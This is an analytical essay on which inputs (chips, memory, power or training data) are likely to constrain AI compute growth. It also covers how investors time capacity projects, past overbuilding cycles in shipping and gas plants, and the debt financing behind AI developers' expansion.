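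Rental prices for accelerators rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. This shows that working computers are scarce, but a shortage of either chips or power would raise rental prices. The prices of the inputs are better evidence of which is scarcer. Memory prices rose by 270 per cent, far more than the 46 per cent premium that one buyer paid for an early turbine slot. Regulated electricity prices can't show how scarce power is, because PJM's have stayed at their cap.

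Waiting lists exaggerate both shortages because they include duplicate requests. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes an announced data centre as a claim on power, land, equipment and political permission, not as electricity use. Orders with deposits are more reliable evidence, and buyers have recently been paying deposits for both memory and turbines.

On balance, chips and especially memory limited the world's AI capacity in 2026, while power limited many individual sites in the United States. Local power shortages need not reduce the world's total, because chips that a company can't power in Virginia can soon be used in Texas if another company has a powered building there.

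### Why a data shortage would look different

A developer that runs out of useful text can still use its accelerators to serve customers, so a data shortage does not leave chips idle. The signs of a shortage would be slower improvement in new models and higher prices for expert work.

The argument that data will run short first is that spending more money does little to increase the supply of human text. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that the whole indexed web would provide about 30 times as much text as the largest training set known at the time. A model 30 times as large could learn from that text efficiently, so training it would take 900 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than half of what Epoch AI expected power and chips to allow, so with text alone, data would have run short first. Epoch AI ranked data lower as a constraint because it expected images,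 video and audio to at least double the supply, though it was unsure how much they would improve a model's reasoning.

Synthetic data could remove the limit, but generating it takes compute. The study estimated that generating a training set good enough for a model ten times as large as its generator would take about as much compute as training the new model, doubling the total. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training.

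Since then, training models on tasks that a computer can check has weakened the case that data is a general limit. Where checking is slow, as in laboratory work, a shortage of data could still limit what models can do, even while total use of AI keeps growing.

### China has the power and lacks the chips

China has expanded its electricity supply much faster than the United States, but only about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there.

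Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts of IT power and cost $6.4 billion. Its computing power was about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's in early November 2026, and Colossus 2 has grown since. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.4 for a real H100 and its share of the server. It cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at New Carlisle.

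Cheap power can compensate for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of chips. Horinger's 170 megawatts would support about 120,000 H100s, still only a tenth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 and Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million at that time.

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory as Chinese production grows, but it should get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

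China could close some of this gap quickly by importing chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that opposes selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, estimates that 3 million of them would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Export controls therefore cause much of China's shortage, and we can't tell from the comparison which input runs short first in a country that is free to buy chips. The comparison does show that abundant electricity has done little to make up for the lack of chips.

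### Why one laboratory can outgrow the world

OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Its compute roughly quadrupled while the world's tripled, so its share of the total rose by about 40 per cent.

A laboratory can expand by outbidding other users as long as those users hold most of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. With the laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still below half. The rest is used to select posts and advertisements on social media, run smaller companies' models, generate images and do scientific work. As OpenAI and Anthropic outbid these users, their growth is weak evidence of how fast the world can add power and chips. Customers who cannot pay the higher rents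 run short first.

Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories have taken most of this compute, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year.

### Are people asking for more tokens than the world can produce?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of tokens with the demand. To estimate supply, it assumes that 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, all run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. It adjusts the chips' theoretical speeds to match 111 test runs on real machines.

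| Input per request | Output the chips could produce |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second |

The researchers expect this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. They used several rough indicators of demand. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers had each grown about tenfold in a year. They also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

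For short requests, supply was five times the highest of these demand figures. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand catches up in about 18 months, around mid-2027. For the longest requests, the highest demand figure was already eight times supply.

The growth rate for demand is the weakest part of the comparison. Google could process ten times as many tokens only because more chips, smaller models and better software gave it the capacity. The tenfold figure measures growth in the tokens companies supplied, but a comparison with the supply of Kimi tokens requires the growth in demand for one model at one price. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which models produced the tokens, and that falling prices encouraged people to use more.

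Supply for agents has also grown faster than this. Epoch AI later estimated that it grew 4.6-fold in a year. A shortage is still likely, and Anthropic has already reduced how much customers can use at busy hours. But the gap between demand and supply is probably growing more slowly than the headline figures imply, and it would exist whether chips or power were limiting supply.

### Does the IEA's forecast fit current chip growth?

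In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. That projection would be too low if chip sales keep growing as they have.

If AI's power needs grow 1.8-fold a year, they would rise from 30 gigawatts in late 2025 to about 400 by mid-2030. EPRI assumes that AI data centres use 70 per cent of their capacity on average, so AI alone would draw an average of more than 280 gigawatts, two and a half times the IEA's figure for all data centres.

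Under the IEA's figure, data centres' electricity use would double by 2030, adding about 57 gigawatts on average. Even if AI took all of that increase, on top of the roughly 16 gigawatts it averaged in 2025, it would average about 73 gigawatts in 2030, enough for only about 104 gigawatts of capacity. Its power use would grow by 36 per cent a year and its compute 1.9-fold a year. At the current pace, AI would pass 104 gigawatts of capacity in early 2028.

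EPRI also projected a little over 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2030, but it started from 10 gigawatts in 2025, whereas the later estimate for the end of that year was 30. Starting from 30 gigawatts, EPRI's annual growth rates of 60 to 70 per cent would lead to more than 300 gigawatts in 2030.

Money will probably slow the growth in chip sales. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. To keep chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to reach about $14 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the world economy. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The IEA's figure therefore looks too low, but not by as much as the chip trend suggests.

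### The inputs side by side

The table lists the estimates for each input. The growth rates describe different things, so they are not directly comparable. For example, memory makers' total output grows by about a quarter a year, but the amount going to AI can grow much faster as phone makers' share shrinks.

| Input | Lead time | Growth in supply | Supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | 3–7 years | 3% in two years (PJM) | 0.02 over two years |
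| On-site gas power | 15–36 months | 23% a year (one engine maker's plan) | Not measured, higher than the grid's |
| Accelerators | 6 months from existing factories, 2–5 years from new ones | About 60% a year in number, 150% in computing power | Below 0.7 over one year |
| Memory | 2–3 years | 16–25% a year | 0.05–0.19 over one year |
| Text written by people | Days to months for existing text | 0–10% a year | Near zero for new text |
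| Tasks with automatic checks | Days to months | Not published | High in mathematics and programming |

The next table gives rough judgements of how likely each input is to be the first to limit AI's growth worldwide, assuming developers still have the money and customers to expand.

| Horizon | Chips and memory | Power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 3 years | 40% | 50% | 10% |
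| 5 years | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 10 years | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Over one year, memory is the most likely limit, because the factories that open in 2027 will not reach full output in time. The main reason for doubt is that chips may arrive in the United States before there are buildings ready for them. For the United States alone, power and chips are about equally likely to be the limit.

By late 2029, the new memory factories should be running at full output, and power becomes slightly more likely than chips to be the tighter limit. New customers for large turbines will still be waiting for delivery, and a data centre that applies for a grid connection today may still be waiting too if it needs a new power line. But developers have ordered 75 gigawatts of on-site power, and if most of it arrives on time, chips will remain the tighter limit.

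Over five years, power supply can expand in more ways. Plants ordered now will be running by then, and builders respond to prices where the rules let them. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that developers in Texas built so much solar power that the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93 per cent of its value in the most expensive hour in 2020 to 39 per cent in 2025. Chipmakers, meanwhile, will have less phone and PC capacity left to switch to AI chips, so most of their growth will have to come from new factories.

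Every kind of plant and factory in the table can be built within ten years, so which input runs short first depends on what money cannot speed up. Power or chips will still limit how much AI people use, but what AI can do is more likely to be limited by data from experiments and projects that take months or years to give a result. This ten-year ranking deserves little confidence, because AI systems may by then be designing the experiments, the chips and the power plants.

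## Where investment pays off on different horizons

The input that most limits AI can change before a new project is ready. A factory ordered in 2026 may not open until 2030, and by then its product may be plentiful and another input scarce. A project therefore gains from a shortage only if it starts producing before the shortage ends.

### What a shortage is worth to an investor

Economists call the extra income from scarcity a rent. It is what an owner earns beyond the amount that covers costs and a normal return on the investment. Suppose that a project would earn a rent of $1 billion a year for as long as the shortage lasts, and that the investor discounts later income by 10 per cent a year. The rent is then worth this much today:

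value = $1 billion × [1.1^(−L) − 1.1^(−T)] ÷ 0.095

L is the project's lead time in years and T is the number of years until the shortage ends. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 1.1 spreads the income evenly over each year. If L is equal to or greater than T, the value is zero.

| Project delivers after | Shortage ends in 5 years | A five-year glut follows | Shortage lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
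| 6 months | $3.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
| 2 years | $2.2 billion | $1.4 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 5 years | 0 | −$0.7 billion | $5.0 billion |

In the glut, the project earns $300 million a year less than it needs to cover its costs and a normal return. In the last column, demand keeps outgrowing supply. If the rent also rose by 10 per cent a year during those 20 years, the rise would cancel the discounting. The five-year project would then be worth $15 billion and the six-month one $19.5 billion, so being late would matter much less.

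Cutting a project's lead time from two years to six months is worth $1.3 billion in every column of the table. An investor can therefore decide to pay for a shorter lead time without knowing exactly when the shortage will end, as long as it lasts more than two years. But the decision to start a five-year project depends almost entirely on when the shortage ends.

Earnings also depend on how long the asset lasts. An accelerator that arrives in six months and wears out five years later earns $3.8 billion from the 20-year shortage, less than half as much as a power plant with the same rent. T is the time until the input that the asset provides stops being scarce. If chips become the tighter limit, a power plant loses its rent even while computing remains expensive.

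### From software to reactors

| Lead time | Investments | Who can invest | What could strand them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | Software efficiency, fuller use of existing chips, training environments, flexible power contracts | AI developers, cloud companies, startups | Rivals copy the software, models outgrow the tasks |
| 1–3 years | On-site power, packaging, extra machines in existing factories | Equipment makers, chipmakers, power specialists, rich developers | Grid power arrives early, package designs change |
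| 3–7 years | New chip and memory factories, turbine plants, transmission lines | Chipmakers, turbine makers, utilities | Supply catches up first, customers withdraw |
| Over 7 years | Reactors, new chip technologies | Governments, utilities, the richest technology companies | Cheaper alternatives arrive earlier |

Software is the safest of these investments because it costs little and improves chips a company already owns. If a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion, getting 10 per cent more useful work from its chips is worth about $5 billion of new construction. The energy analyst Amory Lovins reports in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) that new software doubled the efficiency of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, after their release. He also argues that flexible data centres could probably run on existing plants and grids for the rest of this decade.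 A developer who agrees to cut power use at peak hours loses very little if the shortage ends early.

Over one to three years, the cheapest new supply usually comes from existing factories. GE Vernova's *2025 Investor Update* (2025) describes installing about 400 new machines in the company's South Carolina turbine factory over two years and adding weekend shifts, which the company expected to yield another 2 gigawatts of turbines a year. A French factory could supply 2 gigawatts more by making an older, less efficient model, with no new capital spending. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* projects that the world's turbine makers will add 35 gigawatts of annual capacity by 2030, almost all of it at existing plants.

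Newcomers are also selling equipment for on-site power. SemiAnalysis reports that the South Korean company Doosan has an order for 1.9 gigawatts of turbines for xAI, and that Boom Supersonic, which is developing an airliner, has a 1.2-gigawatt contract with Crusoe. Modern Power Systems warns that established turbine makers could lose a lot of business to engines, batteries and renewables if they cannot deliver faster. Owners can resell generators they no longer need, but a packaging line is harder to reuse if chip designers switch to a different type of package.

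New turbine factories are a much riskier way to profit from the present shortage. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company is already taking reservations for 2031. But *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) expects worldwide additions of gas power plants to peak at 96 gigawatts in 2030 and then settle at about 60 gigawatts a year. BloombergNEF expects makers to have the capacity to build 102 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2030. If both forecasts are right, about 40 per cent of that capacity could stand idle soon afterwards. Luckow expects makers to expand capacity by only about 30 per cent. If they start from BloombergNEF's figure for today, that would still leave nearly a third idle.

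This helps explain why manufacturers expand in stages. GE Vernova plans to expand gas turbine production from 20 to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, but an analyst says the expansion depends on firm future orders (quoted in Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*).

An asset with many possible customers is a safer investment. Data centres account for only about a quarter of Siemens Energy's turbine orders (Bigica 2026, *The Gigawatt Era*), so the company would keep most of that business if data centres stopped buying. Factories for high-bandwidth memory depend much more heavily on AI. Transmission lines can serve homes and other industries, though a line to a remote data-centre campus may have no other use.

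Reactors arrive too late to profit from a five-year shortage. Even in the 20-year case, a project that delivers after ten years earns a rent of only $2.5 billion. GE Vernova has signed a preliminary agreement for up to $100 billion of investment in small modular reactors in the United States, but those reactors will have to compete on cost rather than rely on scarcity.

New chip technologies are even slower and less certain. Lovins cites experiments in which analogue chips that calculate inside their memory used about a thousandth of the energy of graphics processors. These laboratory results cover only some operations, so they are weak evidence of how much energy a complete accelerator would save. But if the technology worked at scale, it could strand power plants that owners had expected to run for decades.

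### How investors overbuild

Suppose a region is short of 10 gigawatts, and ten companies each respond to the high price by ordering 3 gigawatts, without allowing for what the other nine will build. Their plants take four years to build, so the price stays high in the meantime and attracts further orders. Then the 30 gigawatts open at about the same time and the price collapses.

The best measurements of this mistake come from cargo shipping, because ships take 18 to 36 months to build and hundreds of companies own them. Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied dry bulk carriers from 1976 to 2011. In 2001 a five-year-old ship of a common size rented for $5,325 a day and cost $14 million. By December 2007 a ship of the same size and age rented for $61,000 a day and cost $89 million. Orders for new ships grew from less than 10 per cent of the fleet in 2001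 to more than 75 per cent in August 2008. By 2011 rents and prices had almost returned to their 2001 levels.

Over the whole period, high earnings predicted low returns for anyone who bought a ship then. Greenwood and Hanson fitted a model to the data and estimated that owners anticipated only about half of their competitors' response. Owners also overestimated how long high demand would last. Typically, 46 per cent of a rise in demand remained after two years, about when a newly ordered ship would arrive, but owners behaved as if 64 per cent would remain.

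The American gas-plant boom that began in the late 1990s followed the same course. *Footnote to History* recalls that turbine sales had peaked at about 10 gigawatts a year in the 1980s and now passed 60. In September 2000, Seiple and Leitner (2000), in *US Heading For Merchant Plant Overdevelopment*, warned that some regions could have a glut as early as the following year, just after investors had put in more than $30 billion. Developers nevertheless planned to add 380 gigawatts to a system of 750 gigawatts, according to Schaal, in *Why it happened?*

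In the first seven months of 2002, developers cancelled or postponed nearly 82 gigawatts of power plants, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times (2002). But plants already under construction kept opening, and 77 gigawatts came online that year, the peak of the boom. Additions then fell every year, to 20 gigawatts in 2005, as Power Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days* shows. The slowdown came too late to prevent financial damage, and PA Consulting Group (2003) described severely depressed prices and looming bankruptcies.

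Telecoms companies made a larger forecasting error. Internet traffic roughly doubled each year during much of the 1990s, but investors extrapolated from a few periods in 1995 and 1996 when it doubled in 100 days. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, compared with 8-fold if it doubles every year. Lovins reports that 97 per cent of the optical fibre was still unused in 2002, and that the fibre took a decade to start making money. Memory-chip makers have been through similar cycles.

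### Is an electricity bubble forming?

Lovins warned in May 2025 that AI could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of overbuilding in electricity. He recalled that in 1999 the coal industry predicted that information technology would need half of America's electricity by 2020. Data centres still used less than 5 per cent in 2024. His main argument is that a thermal power plant takes 20 to 30 years to pay for itself, while the energy AI needs for each answer may fall by about 75 per cent a year.

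So far, demand for AI has outgrown these savings. Lovins put AI's share of data-centre power in 2025 at 11 per cent, which implies an average of 5 or 6 gigawatts worldwide. Epoch AI's later estimates imply about 16 gigawatts. Lovins was too sceptical about near-term demand, but we can't infer from a few years of rapid growth that a power plant will still have customers in 2045.

Gorshkov and Hentov of the asset manager State Street argue in *The AI value chain* that the AI buildout does not yet look like an overbuild, because so many parts of the supply chain are short. Present scarcity is weak evidence, since ships were also scarce in 2007, before a glut. Turbine orders are better evidence. The three largest makers have orders and reservations for about 220 gigawatts. Even if all those turbines went to the United States, they would add only 18 per cent to its generating capacity, compared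 with the 51 per cent that developers planned around 2001. A glut of gas plants on the earlier scale therefore looks unlikely, although individual regions could still build too much.

*AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) finds a danger of building too few power plants. Its model uses figures for Texas and starts with 63 gigawatts of supply at an average wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour. Data centres add 6 gigawatts of demand a year, before any response to the price. A single investor owns all the power plants and chooses how much effort to put into building more.

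Each new plant lowers the price that all the others receive. On the model's starting figures, one more gigawatt would lower the price by about 66 cents. The new plant would take in about $29,000 an hour, but the investor's existing plants would lose about $42,000. The investor therefore waits for demand to raise the price before building more, and slows down again as new plants open. If the investor makes the most profitable choices for six years, the price ends up at about $46–49. When Crosier and colleagues instead let plants open at the average rate of the past decade, it ends up at only about $33.

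The result depends heavily on the plants having one owner. A company with 5 per cent of the plants would lose only about $2,000 an hour on its existing ones, so it would build much sooner. Texas has many power companies, which makes overbuilding a more likely mistake there than the model suggests. The model fits turbines and memory better, because three suppliers dominate each market.

### Sharing the risk through contracts

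AI developers also have to commit to computing capacity before they know how much demand they will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too much hurts a developer's profit margins, while buying too little loses customers to rivals. Prepayments and long contracts split this risk between the developer and its suppliers.

GE Vernova asks customers to pay to reserve a place in its production schedule. Two Kentucky utilities, for example, paid $25 million to reserve one turbine for a plant due to start in 2030, according to GridLab (2026). Larger down payments were the main reason the company raised its 2025 forecast of free cash flow by $500 million. The payments help fund expansion and discourage customers from reserving turbines they don't need.

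Deposits do not prevent a glut, however. Turbine makers also demanded non-refundable deposits in the late 1990s, and many buyers still ordered plants that the market did not need. A customer serious enough to pay a deposit can still be wrong about demand. The deposit is also small compared with the cost of a large gas plant, so a customer whose prospects worsen may choose to forfeit it.

A long-term contract to buy the output protects the supplier better. Semafor reported in March 2025 that such contracts would make it easier for turbine manufacturers to persuade shareholders to pay for expansion, but that technology companies had not yet signed them. The protection grows with the length of the contract. Suppose an asset must earn equal payments for 20 years to recover its cost with a 10 per cent return. A five-year contract at that price covers 45 per cent of the cost and a ten-year contract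 covers 72 per cent, and the owner bears the risk for the rest.

Lovins proposes that state regulators make data-centre developers guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance. An insurer would charge more for a developer with doubtful prospects, so the premium would put a market price on the risk of default. The guarantee would also protect households from paying for power plants that a failed data centre no longer needs. But the requirement would favour the richest companies, which can offer guarantees cheaply.

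### Can AI developers run out of money?

Investors will need to pay for all of this before it earns anything. An article in The Information presents the view that capital has become the main bottleneck, and puts the cost of meeting projected demand for data centres in 2030 at close to $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that have to borrow heavily to buy chips. Such companies may well run short of money before they run short of power or chips.

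In August 2026, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic had announced this expansion when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. A separate company borrows $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the equipment.

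| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | If Anthropic defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, with no support |

Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, has agreed to cover up to $29 billion of losses on the first two parts. Lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower on A2 than on B, which saves about $660 million a year on $24 billion. Part of that saving arises because A2 is repaid before B, so Broadcom's promise is worth less than the full $660 million a year.

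Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, where Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings and so bears the risk of slow construction. Google bears much of the risk that Fluidstack fails, but lenders still charge 7.75 per cent interest.

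Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading developers. The evidence supports this for the next year or so, because lenders committed the money before Anthropic's revenue took off, and some accepted the risk without a guarantee. The evidence is less reassuring for later years. The companies behind the TPU financing want to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, which would take up to $690 billion of debt at the same cost per gigawatt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, its guarantees could approach $580 billion before customers repaid anything.

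Those guarantees would also be weakest when lenders needed them most, because a collapse in demand for AI would reduce Anthropic's ability to pay, the resale value of the TPUs and Broadcom's own sales at the same time. Lenders can withdraw credit quickly in such conditions. Platt's *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries* lists the withdrawal of credit among the causes of the gas-plant bust.

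AI companies can also raise money by selling shares. If Anthropic sold $80 billion of shares, for example, the proceeds would pay for two years of computing at its recent rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, or less than a year if its spending kept quadrupling annually. Shareholders could fund the next expansion, but continued growth at this pace depends on revenue.

### When the public gains more than the investor

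Some investments are worth making even though no single company would profit from them. Suppose a data centre needs a 1-gigawatt power line, which costs $1 billion, and a 2-gigawatt line would cost $1.4 billion. The first developer has no reason to pay the extra $400 million. But if a second data centre comes later, it will need its own $1 billion line and may wait years for it. Building the larger line at the start would have saved $600 million overall and most of the wait.

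Spare power plants have a similar problem, because their main benefit is a lower price and a smaller risk of blackouts for everyone on the grid. In the model of Texas, the price rises by about $17 per megawatt-hour when the investor maximizes profit. That increase would cost the other customers, who initially use 55 gigawatts, about $8 billion a year. A public authority that counted this cost would build more plants.

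New data centres do not always raise other customers' bills. Crosier and colleagues cite studies that found lower average prices in American states where electricity demand grew quickly between 2019 and 2024. Those grids had spare capacity, so new customers helped pay for existing lines and plants, but this benefit ends once the spare capacity is used up.

This is a good argument for public investment in capacity ahead of demand, but someone still has to pay if the demand never comes. A review that Lovins cites found that American utilities' ten-year demand forecasts were 17 per cent too high on average between 2006 and 2023. Many utilities can earn a regulated return on whatever they build and pass the cost to their customers, which encourages them to believe high forecasts. Building power lines that several industries could use, and taking deposits from the first customers, carries less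 of this risk than building a power plant for one campus.

Public investment in renewable power can also fail to replace fossil fuels because developers may respond by building larger AI systems. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a government that chooses how much renewable power to provide for AI and a developer that then decides how capable a system to build. If greater capability raises the system's market value at least as fast as its energy use, cheap renewable power can make a larger system worthwhile without ending the use of fossil fuels. If energy use rises faster than market value, the developer is more sensitive to power costs, and enough renewable investment can replace fossil fuels completely.

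Private and public interests differ over data too. Developers pay extra to keep training environments exclusive, although their rivals could use the same tasks at almost no extra cost. A public body could buy tasks in slow fields such as laboratory science and share them with everyone, so that many more models could learn from each experiment.
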